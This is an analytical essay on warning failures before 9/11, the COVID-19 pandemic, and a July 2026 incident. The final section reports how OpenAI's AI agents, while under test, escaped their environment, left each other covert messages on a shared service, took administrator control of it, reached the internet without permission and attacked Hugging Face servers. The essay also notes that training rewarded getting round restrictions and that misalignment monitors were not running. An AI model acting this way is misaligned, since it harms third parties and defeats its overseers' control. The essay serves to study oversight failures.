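The 9/11 Commission divided the causes into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination has become the most famous, although officials had imagined suicide attacks by aircraft. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. In 1999 FAA analysts considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking but judged that terrorists would attempt one only as a last resort, because it would give them no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Air-defence planners considered an exercise in which an airliner hit the Pentagon but dropped the idea, partly because it seemed unrealistic.

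The 9/11 Commission found no routine for following such ideas up. Since Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed a method for anticipating surprise attacks. The method was to work out how an enemy might strike, list the signs that would come first, collect information on those signs, and prepare defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not apply it to aircraft. In the Commission's words, the old methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The Commission believes that if the Center had applied the method, it would soon have seen that al-Qaeda's main difficulty was finding someone willing to die who could fly a large jet, and that suspects taking flying lessons were therefore a sign to look for.

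The Commission found that both Bush and his predecessor, Bill Clinton, understood that bin Laden was dangerous, but not how many people he might kill or how soon. Before the attacks, al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and senior officials thought an invasion of Afghanistan practically inconceivable. The Commission observes that a major effort is hardest to mount while the problem still seems minor, which may be its most important point about leaders. Still, better policy in 2001 would probably have come too late. Clarke conceded that his advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had acted on it at once.

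The government also lacked suitable tools. General Hugh Shelton, the country's senior military officer, developed as many as 13 strike options after 1998 and recommended none of them. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, later wished he had had 500 analysts working on bin Laden threats instead of two.

The evidence is strongest for a failure of management. The Commission compares the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to make them work together. The problem was already visible in 1998, when Tenet declared war in a memo saying he wanted "no resources or people spared". Only a handful of people outside the CIA received it. The NSA's director thought it applied to the CIA, while CIA officials, who believed they were already doing all they could, thought it applied to everyone else.

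### Zegart's count of earlier reform proposals

The Commission lists ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, and Zegart counts 23, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI. If each of the 23 had independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, the agencies would have had a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. Either the opportunities were poorer than they look in hindsight, or the failures had a common cause. These counts are not enough to tell which, because they cover only a plot that succeeded and leave out the plots that the same agencies stopped.

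Zegart argues that the agencies failed for a common reason: they had not adapted to the end of the Cold War. Her evidence comes from documents written before the attacks. Between 1991 and 2001, twelve major unclassified studies of American intelligence or counterterrorism made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about intelligence. By 11 September 2001 the government had fully carried out 35 of the 340, some of which were only for further study, and partly carried out 30. It had acted on another seven to an extent she could not determine, and had done nothing about the other 268 (79%).

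Of the proposals, 84% addressed weaknesses that later mattered. Personnel and information sharing accounted for 106, coordination among agencies for 94, setting priorities for 56, and intelligence from human sources for 31. In the blog post *9/11*, Zegart (2007) cites this to answer the charge of hindsight bias, since the studies were written before the attacks.

This is a good answer, but it has limits. A count gives a minor proposal the same weight as a major one, and some proposals conflicted. For example, most of the studies recommended more spies, while one recommended relying on them less. No one knows what share of such recommendations governments usually adopt, so 10% may be ordinary. Complaints about personnel and coordination would also fit almost any large organisation that later suffered a disaster. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the low adoption rate, because 227 of the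 340 proposals dated from 1997 or earlier.

Zegart gives three reasons why so little changed. First, organisations resist change from within because their members become attached to routines and specialised offices cannot see one another's work. She describes FBI agents who kept case files in shoeboxes instead of entering them in a computer. Second, the officials who could impose change from outside have little to gain from it. Improving the CIA's personnel system wins presidents and members of Congress few votes, and each agency protects its own budget and independence. Third, the American system of government gives opponents many chances to block or weaken a law. These obstacles combined to limit Tenet's authority. He controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget, and the secretary of defence controlled the rest. When he required officers to serve in another agency before promotion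 to senior rank, every agency, including his own, ignored him.

On this account, sensible people can produce a bad system without anyone being negligent. But the same agencies had worked together well in December 1999. Jordan had arrested al-Qaeda members who were planning attacks around the new year, and Ressam's arrest was on front pages. Even the FBI shared information widely, and some of it reached local police and airport managers. The Commission attributes this cooperation partly to existing fears that computers would fail at the millennium, and partly to the publicity. When the danger seemed to pass, the agencies went back to their habits. They could evidently cooperate within their existing structure, though it took an emergency that everyone could see.

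### The reform of 2004 and its critics

After the attacks, the obstacles that Zegart describes gave way for a time. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, following the Commission's main proposals. The act created a director of national intelligence, who would lead all the agencies without also running the CIA, and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), where analysts could combine foreign and domestic reports. It also ordered the president to set up common rules and systems for sharing terrorism information among federal, state and local bodies. Together with the new Department of Homeland Security, the act was the largest restructuring of American intelligence since 1947, according to the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*.

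The director got less power than the Commission had wanted. The Pentagon and its allies in Congress resisted, and the defence secretary kept day-to-day control of the largest agencies, including the NSA. The NCTC could plan counterterrorism operations but could not direct them.

Other critics thought that even this much centralisation was a mistake. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) that the Commission's proposals did not follow from its own history of the plot. Like Betts, he doubted that any reorganisation could reliably prevent surprise. He also thought that a single chief would add a layer between the analysts and the president and reduce the variety of views among agencies. Israel's experience in 1973 gives this last objection some force. *Reinventing the Empire of Secrecy* (2005), an article in the online law journal LLRX, criticised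 reformers for offering the traditional remedies of centralised management, reorganisation and more money without specific actions to correct the faults.

Paul Pillar, a CIA veteran, made a similar case in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011). He argued that the 9/11 Commission had undervalued the strategic warning analysts gave before 2001, and that reorganisation appealed to a public that wanted a fixable cause. Pillar had a stake in the question. He had helped to run the Counterterrorist Center until 1999, and the Commission quotes him as an example of complacency, for writing shortly before the attacks that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" threats. But his objection does not depend on his record. More central control could have helped with Mihdhar, whom several agencies knew about, but it would have done little for the Phoenix memo, which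 never got past the FBI's own headquarters.

### The airliner bombing of 25 December 2009

The new system had its clearest test on Christmas Day 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. They burned but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had trained and equipped him.

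Five weeks earlier his father, a prominent banker, had gone to the American embassy in Nigeria to warn that his son had come under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen. The embassy told Washington, and the NCTC entered the son's name in its database of suspected terrorists. Officials did not put him on the no-fly list because they thought the father's report alone did not meet the standard. Because his name was misspelled, the State Department at first believed he had no American visa, when he had a valid one. Meanwhile, the NSA had intercepted discussions in Yemen about using a Nigerian in an attack.

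The White House reviewed the case within two weeks and concluded that analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC had had access to all the important information. This was an improvement on 2001, when nobody had told the *Cole* investigators about Mihdhar's visa. This time the failure was in interpreting the evidence rather than sharing it. Both organisations were supposed to combine reports from every source, and the overlap was meant as a safeguard, but neither had made anyone responsible for pursuing this threat until it was resolved. A Senate committee later listed 14 points of failure.

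Zegart wrote in 2011 that the reforms had brought major successes, including the killing of bin Laden that year, but that some had created only red tape and fatigue. She cited the Christmas bomber as evidence of serious remaining weaknesses. That case shows that access to information is not enough, because an analyst still needs a reason to look for the right name among hundreds of thousands in a database. It cannot show whether the new system was better overall, since nobody knows how many plots it stopped that the old one would have missed. Congress was still worried about information sharing several years later, when three Senate committees asked the inspectors general of the intelligence community, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice to review it.

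### Specific warning or more imagination

Erik Dahl's comparison of Pearl Harbor and Midway put more weight on precise intelligence and receptive leaders than on imagination. He also studied how terrorist plots fail, using well over a hundred failed plots against American targets. Usually an informant, an undercover officer or a member of the public had provided specific information, and officials had been willing to act on it. In 1993, for example, the FBI stopped a plan to bomb New York landmarks because an informant was working alongside the plotters. *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* praises her book but notes that the 9/11 Commission put more weight on imagination than on organisation.

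The Commission's own evidence gives some support to Dahl's preference for specific information. Clarke testified that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of terrorist threats. An agency cannot defend against that many threats, and it can always imagine more. In 2009, too, the father's visit to the embassy was a more useful warning than speculation about how al-Qaeda might next attack an airliner.

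But foiled plots are a biased sample. The plotters whom informants can catch are those who talk to them, and these are often amateurs. A careful group with a new method may produce no tip until very late, and its plot will appear in Dahl's collection only if it fails. Officials must also recognise a tip when they receive one. In the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case, capable agents sent fairly specific reports, which headquarters set aside because it had no reason to connect flying lessons with an attack. If the Counterterrorist Center had done the exercise that the Commission describes, both reports might have been the precise intelligence that Dahl says works. Imagination is most useful here when it produces a short list of things for collectors to look for, and officials are more likely to be receptive in Dahl's sense where someone has drawn up that list.

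For many years the United States had a national intelligence officer for warning, a senior official whose main duty was to think about attacks that other analysts were not expecting. A 1992 study recommended strengthening the post, but the 9/11 Commission heard that later directors did little with the idea, and responsibility for warning of terrorism passed to the Counterterrorist Center. In 2011 the director of national intelligence abolished the post and made the officers in charge of each region and subject responsible for warning. The argument was that every analyst should warn, and that a separate office might let the others feel excused. The CIA's head of operations had given the Commission much the same answer about the Mihdhar case, saying that everyone involved was responsible for managing it.

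## The COVID-19 pandemic: a threat foreseen and neglected

Unlike the attacks by Japan, Germany, Egypt, Hamas and al-Qaeda, a pandemic involves no secret plan, and health experts had publicly warned governments for years that a severe pandemic would come. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, began seeing patients with an unusual pneumonia that turned out to be caused by a new coronavirus. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, later estimated that the pandemic had led to about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

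President Donald Trump called COVID-19 something that "nobody ever thought would be a problem", according to the Belfer Center's *Foreseeable Unforeseeables*. The policy analyst Michele Wucker (2020) disagreed, writing in the *Washington Post* on 17 March that talk of unforeseeable black swans had given policymakers an excuse for failing to act. She called the pandemic a grey rhino, her term for an obvious threat that people neglect.

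### Wucker's grey rhino

Wucker had been a financial journalist, and she got the idea from two debt crises. In 2001 she wrote about a proposal for Argentina's creditors to give up about 30% of what the country owed them. Bankers called to tell her that everyone thought this had to happen, but that they would lose their jobs if they said so publicly. Argentina defaulted, and the creditors lost more than 70%. A decade later Greece was in similar trouble, but bankers and traders discussed it openly, and private creditors agreed to a large write-down in early 2012. Wucker told an audience at the Carnegie Council in 2016 that she had wanted to know why some leaders act on a looming crisis and others do not.

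*Meet the Gray Rhino*, the opening chapter of Wucker's 2016 book, defines a grey rhino as a highly probable threat that would do great harm, that at least some credible experts have warned about, and that the people who could act neglect. Those people may know what is coming and roughly how bad it will be without knowing when, so they have strategic warning but not necessarily tactical warning. Wucker thinks warnings usually fail because the listener is determined to ignore them, and seldom because the signal is weak. She therefore expects the warning chain to break at its last two steps, belief and action.

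She describes five stages in the response, loosely based on Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief. In denial, leaders refuse to accept the threat or play it down. Then they muddle, admitting the problem but finding reasons to delay dealing with it. When delay no longer works, they start diagnosing, looking for a solution and often quarrelling over it. They panic when the danger is very close, and finally they act, which may happen before or after the harm. People are least willing to pay for prevention at the start, when it costs the least.

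Some of Wucker's reasons for inaction are psychological, such as optimism and the wish to agree with a group. Others would affect even an official who saw the threat clearly. Prevention costs money now, and any benefit comes later. It is also hard, as Wucker says in Ethical Systems' *The Gray Rhino Trump Ignored and Still Tries to Hide*, to show that you helped prevent something that didn't happen. Elected officials can leave the problem to their successors. Voters often let them, she writes in The National's *To avoid the next pandemic you need to know the difference*, because they do not want pain now even if it prevents something much worse later. Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody has to act. In the Greek debt crisis, people could reasonably blame the size of the debt, Germany's trade surplus or the Greeks' own economic policy.

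Waiting can even be prudent when the timing is unknown. The investor Michael Burry began betting against American subprime mortgages in 2005. He was right, but the market did not turn until 2007, and he had to fire half his staff and sell other investments to keep the bet going. He eventually made a fortune, whereas a health minister who stockpiles masks may see them expire unused.

### What the warnings said

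According to Foreign Affairs' *Coronavirus* (2020), the 2003 outbreak of SARS, also caused by a coronavirus, should have been the warning. SARS killed nearly 800 people before health workers stopped it.

The best-known warning of the following years is *A World at Risk*, the first report of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The board published it on 18 September 2019, about three months before the outbreak in Wuhan. It warned that the world was not ready for a fast-moving airborne pandemic, which it said could kill up to 80 million people, and asked leaders to take seven urgent actions.

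The board had also reviewed what earlier panels recommended after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic. Governments had carried out many of those recommendations poorly or not at all, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019). The board called this a "cycle of panic and neglect". Newspapers covered the report the same day, in articles such as Cockburn's *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would kill millions* (2019). At the launch, the head of the WHO said his greatest concern was that this was not a new message (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019).

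Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services tested the government's response to a pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, with other federal agencies and twelve states. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Officials wrote in a draft report in October 2019 that the department lacked the money and the clear legal authority to lead a response. Federal agencies had disagreed about who was in charge, states did not know where to send requests for equipment, and American factories could not make enough masks, needles and syringes. All of these problems recurred in the spring of 2020.

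The intelligence agencies gave similar warnings. In their public threat assessment of January 2019, they told Congress that the United States and the world remained vulnerable to a pandemic that could cause mass death and damage the world economy. The warning came near the end of their list of global threats, after cyber attacks, terrorism, weapons in space and organised crime. In 2008 the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range forecasts for American leaders, had imagined a new respiratory disease emerging by 2025, perhaps in China. It thought avian influenza was the most likely cause but also mentioned the SARS coronavirus.

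These warnings were right about the kind of event. Rodrik (2020) observes in *Will COVID-19 Remake the World?* that experts thought a pandemic of this type was likely, although the virus was new and nobody could have predicted the timing. Nobody knew beforehand either that people without symptoms would spread it so readily, which made it much harder to contain than SARS.

Most planners had prepared for influenza. The Stanford Daily's *We’re still not prepared for the next pandemic* describes American preparations in the decade after 2009 as focused on this grave but narrow threat. Britain's 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop an influenza pandemic from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The public inquiry into Britain's response concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Yet in October 2019 an American exercise called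 Event 201 had simulated a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus that spread to humans from pigs. Thomas Schelling's complaint about Pearl Harbor, that planners fix on a few familiar dangers, applies to the choice of virus but not to the wider danger of a pandemic, which planners had foreseen.

Experts also misjudged who was ready. That same month, an index co-produced by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for preparedness. Both went on to have high death rates. The index measured laboratories, plans and other capacities, which are weak evidence of whether leaders will use them in time.

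### January and February 2020

Tactical warning began on 31 December 2019, when the WHO learned of a notice from Wuhan's health authorities about pneumonia of unknown cause. On 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that the disease was spreading between people, and three days later they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. On 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency, a week after its advisers had split over whether to do so. By then, doctors had confirmed about 10,000 cases.

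That day the scientist William Haseltine (2020), in *The United States isn’t defenseless against the coronavirus, but it is unprepared*, contradicted Trump's assurance that the government had the virus "totally under control". On 4 February Jeremy Konyndyk (2020), who had run American disaster relief abroad during the Ebola epidemic, published *It’s time for a ‘no regrets’ approach to coronavirus*, which urged governments to prepare at once, even at the risk of overreacting. In later testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca, he explained that the virus had overwhelmed modern hospitals in Wuhan, a fairly wealthy city, so there was little reason to think that other developed places would be spared. This was a better argument than a rising case count, because a mild disease would not have filled Wuhan's hospitals, while a rising count could mean only that doctors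 were testing more people.

The United States began restricting travel from China on 2 February but did much less at home. The government's disease control agency sent state laboratories a test with a faulty component, and regulators did not let other laboratories freely use their own tests until 29 February. Officials therefore could not tell for most of the month how far the virus had spread, and the low number of confirmed cases seemed to support the view that it was under control. When a senior official at the agency told Americans on 25 February to expect severe disruption to daily life, share prices fell and Trump was angry. Two days later he said that the virus would one day disappear "like a miracle".

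In Britain, Boris Johnson did not chair the government's emergency committee on the virus until 2 March 2020. The public inquiry called February "a lost month" in its second report, published in November 2025. It cited modelling which suggested that if the lockdown of 23 March had begun a week earlier, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July, a reduction of nearly half. That estimate depends on the modellers' assumptions about how people would have behaved without an order.

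Weeks mattered so much because infections multiply. In late January researchers at Imperial College London estimated that each infected person was infecting 2.6 others, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.5. If each round of infection takes about a week, a three-week delay multiplies the number of infected people by 2.6³, or about 18. The multiple is about 3 at the low end of the range and 43 at the high end. A leader who waited for more certainty would probably get it, but would then face a much larger epidemic.

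Officials also had respectable reasons to hesitate. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and stopped the programme when some of them developed a paralysing illness. In 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of another swine flu, which proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat. An interview in the Berggruen Institute's *Unprepared* suggests that the WHO was wary of the word "pandemic" because the word might provoke intense and perhaps counterproductive reactions. The WHO did not use it for COVID-19 until 11 March.

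Governments elsewhere acted on the same news. Taiwanese officials began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. South Korean officials met test manufacturers in late January and approved the first test on 4 February. SARS had killed dozens of people in Taiwan, and MERS, a related virus, had killed dozens in South Korea in 2015. Recent experience seems to have helped more than a high preparedness score, although Taiwan also benefited from being an island. *Black and White Swans* (Rojas, 2020) points out that places outside China effectively had advance notice of this outbreak. The commanders at Pearl Harbor had no comparable notice until the morning of the attack.

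### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, who coined the term "black swan", was irritated when people applied it to the pandemic. According to *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan*, an article in the *New Yorker*, he had never meant it as "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". He called the pandemic a white swan, an event that he and others had predicted. Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, also said it was neither a black swan nor improbable. McGillivray (2020), in *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event?*, worried that the label would make people think such disasters are astronomically rare, so that they would not prepare for the next one, and that it would let those who failed to prepare for this one escape blame.

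As early as 26 January, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) called for governments to restrict movement while they still knew little about the virus. It argued that past outbreaks would lead forecasters to underestimate the spread, because travel connected people more closely than ever. Estimates of how many people each case infected, on average, would also tend to be too low in a small early sample, because a few people infect very many others. Checking passengers' temperatures might fail if people without symptoms could pass the virus on. The paper argued that reducing contact was the one measure that would work whatever the virus turned out to be like.

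This was good advice for late January, especially the point about symptoms. But Norman and colleagues also claimed that nearly all the uncertainty made the problem potentially worse, and that early estimates of the death rate were too low because deaths lag behind cases. The early figures of 2% to 3% of known cases overstated an infected person's risk of dying, because doctors had missed many mild infections.

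Norman and colleagues' broader argument is about ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. If each pandemic had a 1% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would be 37%, and the chance of surviving five hundred would be less than 1%. They conclude that governments should not weigh costs against benefits in such cases. This conclusion depends on the risk persisting. If people learned enough from each pandemic to halve the risk from the next, the chance of surviving all future ones would be about 98%. The argument also provides no way to tell which outbreaks deserve drastic measures. A government that followed it strictly would have had to restrict movement for SARS, MERS and every new influenza.

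### Testing the concept

A severe pandemic can be "highly probable" over a century and still be unlikely in any one term of office. In a set of lecture slides, the historian Niall Ferguson (2020) counts 20 pandemics that each killed more than 0.05% of the world's people. His count uses data from Taleb and a colleague that cover some 2,500 years, which gives an average of one such pandemic every 125 years. The true chance may be higher, because ancient records miss many epidemics and modern travel spreads disease faster. If it is 2% a year, the chance of such a pandemic is 8% in a four-year term, 18% in a decade and 64% in fifty years.

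People also tend to say a threat was probable once it has happened. Lall (2020), in *Once upon a time there were black swans*, lists many warnings from before 2020, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *COVID-19 Is No Black Swan* adds Britain's risk register as another. Neither discusses how many other threats had equally impressive lists of warnings but did not materialise.

When an audience member asked Wucker about earthquakes and Ebola in 2016, she called many natural disasters "recurring rhinos" because people know they will happen at some point. She had struggled with how to classify a great earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, which she gave a chance of one in ten or less over fifty years. She admitted that the line for what counts as probable was "a little bit strange", but still counted the earthquake as a grey rhino. Her choice is reasonable as advice about earthquakes, but it stretches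 "highly probable" to mean little more than "worth preparing for".

A list of visible threats also does not rank them. In her chapter, Wucker writes of a worse pandemic that "it's not a matter of if but when", but she lists it alongside debt, water shortages, youth unemployment and cyber attacks. In 2016, her five leading "gray rhinos", her term for obvious but neglected dangers, were the fragmentation of the European Union, shocks in financial markets, American political instability, climate change and the Middle East. In a May 2019 interview, *The Very Obviousness of a Problem Makes Us Vulnerable to Ignoring It* (Siddiqi, 2019), she named economic inequality, the side effects of monetary policy and climate change. Even Wucker, who coined the term, did not include a pandemic among the three, seven months before the outbreak in Wuhan. This does not discredit her, since the dangers she named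 were real, but it shows that the concept does little to help a leader choose among threats.

She told Jaye (2017), in *Do “Gray Rhinos” Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*, that leaders should ask which threat is coming fastest, which would do the most damage, which is easiest to deal with and whether solving one would help with others. These questions are sensible but can give conflicting answers. Solving climate change would help with many other problems but is hard, while stockpiling masks is easy but helps with few other problems. She also placed artificial intelligence among the "unidentified" rhinos, her category for threats whose nature is still unclear.

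Someone at the Carnegie Council raised a different difficulty, that other people might see Wucker's rhino as a squirrel, noticing the same problem but judging it less important. Wucker granted that what counts as a rhino depends partly on who you are, but added that a problem the powerful ignore because it hurts only others may eventually reach them too. This is a good answer for a pandemic, which reaches everyone, but it does not settle disputes about how much to spend.

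Much of what looks like neglect was a choice among visible threats. The United States used up most of the protective masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them. The stockpile's managers had a limited budget and spent a large part of it on protection against anthrax and smallpox, which was not a foolish choice after the anthrax letters of 2001.

A rough calculation suggests that governments as a whole were still spending too little. The monitoring board estimated that a severe pandemic could cost about 5% of the world economy. At a 2% annual chance, the expected loss is 0.1% of world output a year. Preparations that cut the loss by a quarter would be worth about 0.025% of output, or some $20 billion a year, before counting any lives saved. But a finance minister with a four-year term has a 92% chance of leaving office before such a pandemic occurs,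 with nothing to show for the money. Wucker's account of incentives explains this better than her account of denial. She accepts that acting too soon has costs, and even that leaders must sometimes let a threat do damage. She replies to those who list the political obstacles that they have given "an explanation, not an excuse", and argues that governments should publish their progress on such threats so that voters can reward prevention.

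### What governments had changed by 2026

The first changes closely followed the cycle of panic and neglect that the board had described. In 2022 governments created a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries improve their laboratories and disease surveillance, and the US Congress established a White House office for pandemic preparedness. By mid-2025 the second Trump administration had left that office with almost no staff. In August 2025 the administration began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with the mRNA technology that had produced some of the first COVID-19 vaccines. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim that many scientists rejected. Britain, by contrast, held the largest pandemic exercise in its history that autumn.

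Amended international health rules took effect in September 2025 and gave the WHO a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The new level may reduce the kind of confusion seen in early 2020, when the WHO raised its formal alarm on 30 January but many governments reacted only when it used the word "pandemic" six weeks later. The United States rejected the amendments and completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026.

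The WHO's member states adopted a separate pandemic agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The day before, they had approved it in committee by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. Under it, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. The agreement does not let the WHO order lockdowns or vaccinations. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they agree on an annex on how to share samples of dangerous viruses and the benefits of research on them. They gave themselves until May 2026 to finish the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

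## The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026: alerts inside an AI company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself. Nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack another company.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI staff had seen the first signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. Most of the public record of those weeks comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

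### The alerts before the attack

On 12 May an agent in a training run used a software service, shared by many of OpenAI's training runs and tests, to leave a note for other agents. Others found it and added their own, although they were supposed to work separately. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents going online without permission. So the first step of the warning chain, collecting the evidence, had worked quickly.

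Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not know about the message board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the team thought the behaviour unimportant, which would be a failure of interpretation, or reported it to someone who did not pass it on.

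The delay may also have made the danger worse. OpenAI was still training the research model that later led the attack, and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that training sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what the model did in July. If it did, the weeks after the May observation were like February 2020, when governments that waited faced a larger epidemic.

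On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its internal research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, so it continued. The responders had identified the right agents and behaviour two weeks before the attack, but they had missed that the agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before the alert. OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July.

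Their advice is easier to understand given that they were testing hacking ability. Such a test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so once the responders had traced the scan to ExploitGym, they had an innocent explanation for it. Israeli analysts had explained away Egyptian troop movements in 1973 in much the same way. But the test did not explain why agents with separate tasks were exchanging messages. This was mainly a failure of interpretation, although judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had already investigated and found harmless.

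Late on 4 July, the shared service failed under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests because of the outage, not because of any decision about the agents. Responders investigating the next day found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next two days they blocked the route the agents had used, told the software's developer about the flaw and rebuilt the service. Rebuilding it also erased the message board, though that was not the purpose. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

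The responders believed this warning and acted on it within hours. But the leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they treated the incident as a software flaw. Repairing the flaw did not solve the whole problem. Early on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they started a new message board.

This sequence makes it harder to blame everything on the advice of 27 June. If the staff had stopped the test that day, repaired the flaw and started again, the agents might have found another way out, as they did in July. An earlier stop would have helped only if someone had used it to ask why the agents were cooperating and whether to resume the tests. The team that had watched the agents in May could have told the July responders that the problem was not new.

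### Two companies investigating one attack

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations.

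Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that its agents had taken control of an internal service, but nobody seems to have asked whether the same agents could also have broken into Hugging Face. The question was less obvious then than it is now, because Hugging Face hosts so much AI software that it has many potential attackers.

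OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, this time about agents inside OpenAI's network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, but still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible by trying to warn the victim, a week after the attack had ended.

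Each company held part of the evidence, as the CIA and FBI had in 2001. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, while OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped its controls but not where they had gone. If OpenAI had told outside companies on 5 July what it had found, Hugging Face might have known sooner whom to call, but OpenAI would first have had to recognize that the incident concerned others.

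OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but OpenAI did not mention the alerts of May, June and early July. It disclosed the May observation and the 27 June advice in its report five weeks later.

### What two employees had told executives

Months before the attack, two employees had emailed OpenAI's executives a broader warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times reported this on 29 September in an article that also appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees told the Times that OpenAI had added no security protocols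 in response to their warning.

This was strategic warning, because the employees identified a weakness but could not say when it would matter or whom it would harm. They were right about the weakness. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the company intends) had not been running in the tests that led to the attack.

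This warning went further along the chain than any other. It reached top executives, and the answer the newspaper describes was about the timetable, not whether the employees were right. On this account, the chain broke at the last step, because the executives put the release date ahead of better monitoring. They may also have doubted that the danger was serious, in which case the chain broke earlier, at the step of believing the warning.

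The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The reporters saw the messages but gave no exact date for them and did not name the executives who replied. They also disclosed that their newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. The employees said colleagues had raised other concerns about the tests for months, and the company had dismissed these concerns or acted on them too slowly. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". The article does not quote him denying the exchange.

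Five people later told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with executives and the board for years, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*. These were mostly about staff having too much access to internal documents and poorly checked software tools. The concerns make it more plausible that executives gave security a low priority, but they do not show that anyone else had predicted agents escaping from a test.

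### OpenAI's verdict and its new rules

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Some coverage reported this as a larger admission, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The difference matters because OpenAI did respond before the attack, on 5 July, and the attack still happened, so an earlier response would have prevented it only if it had also been more effective.

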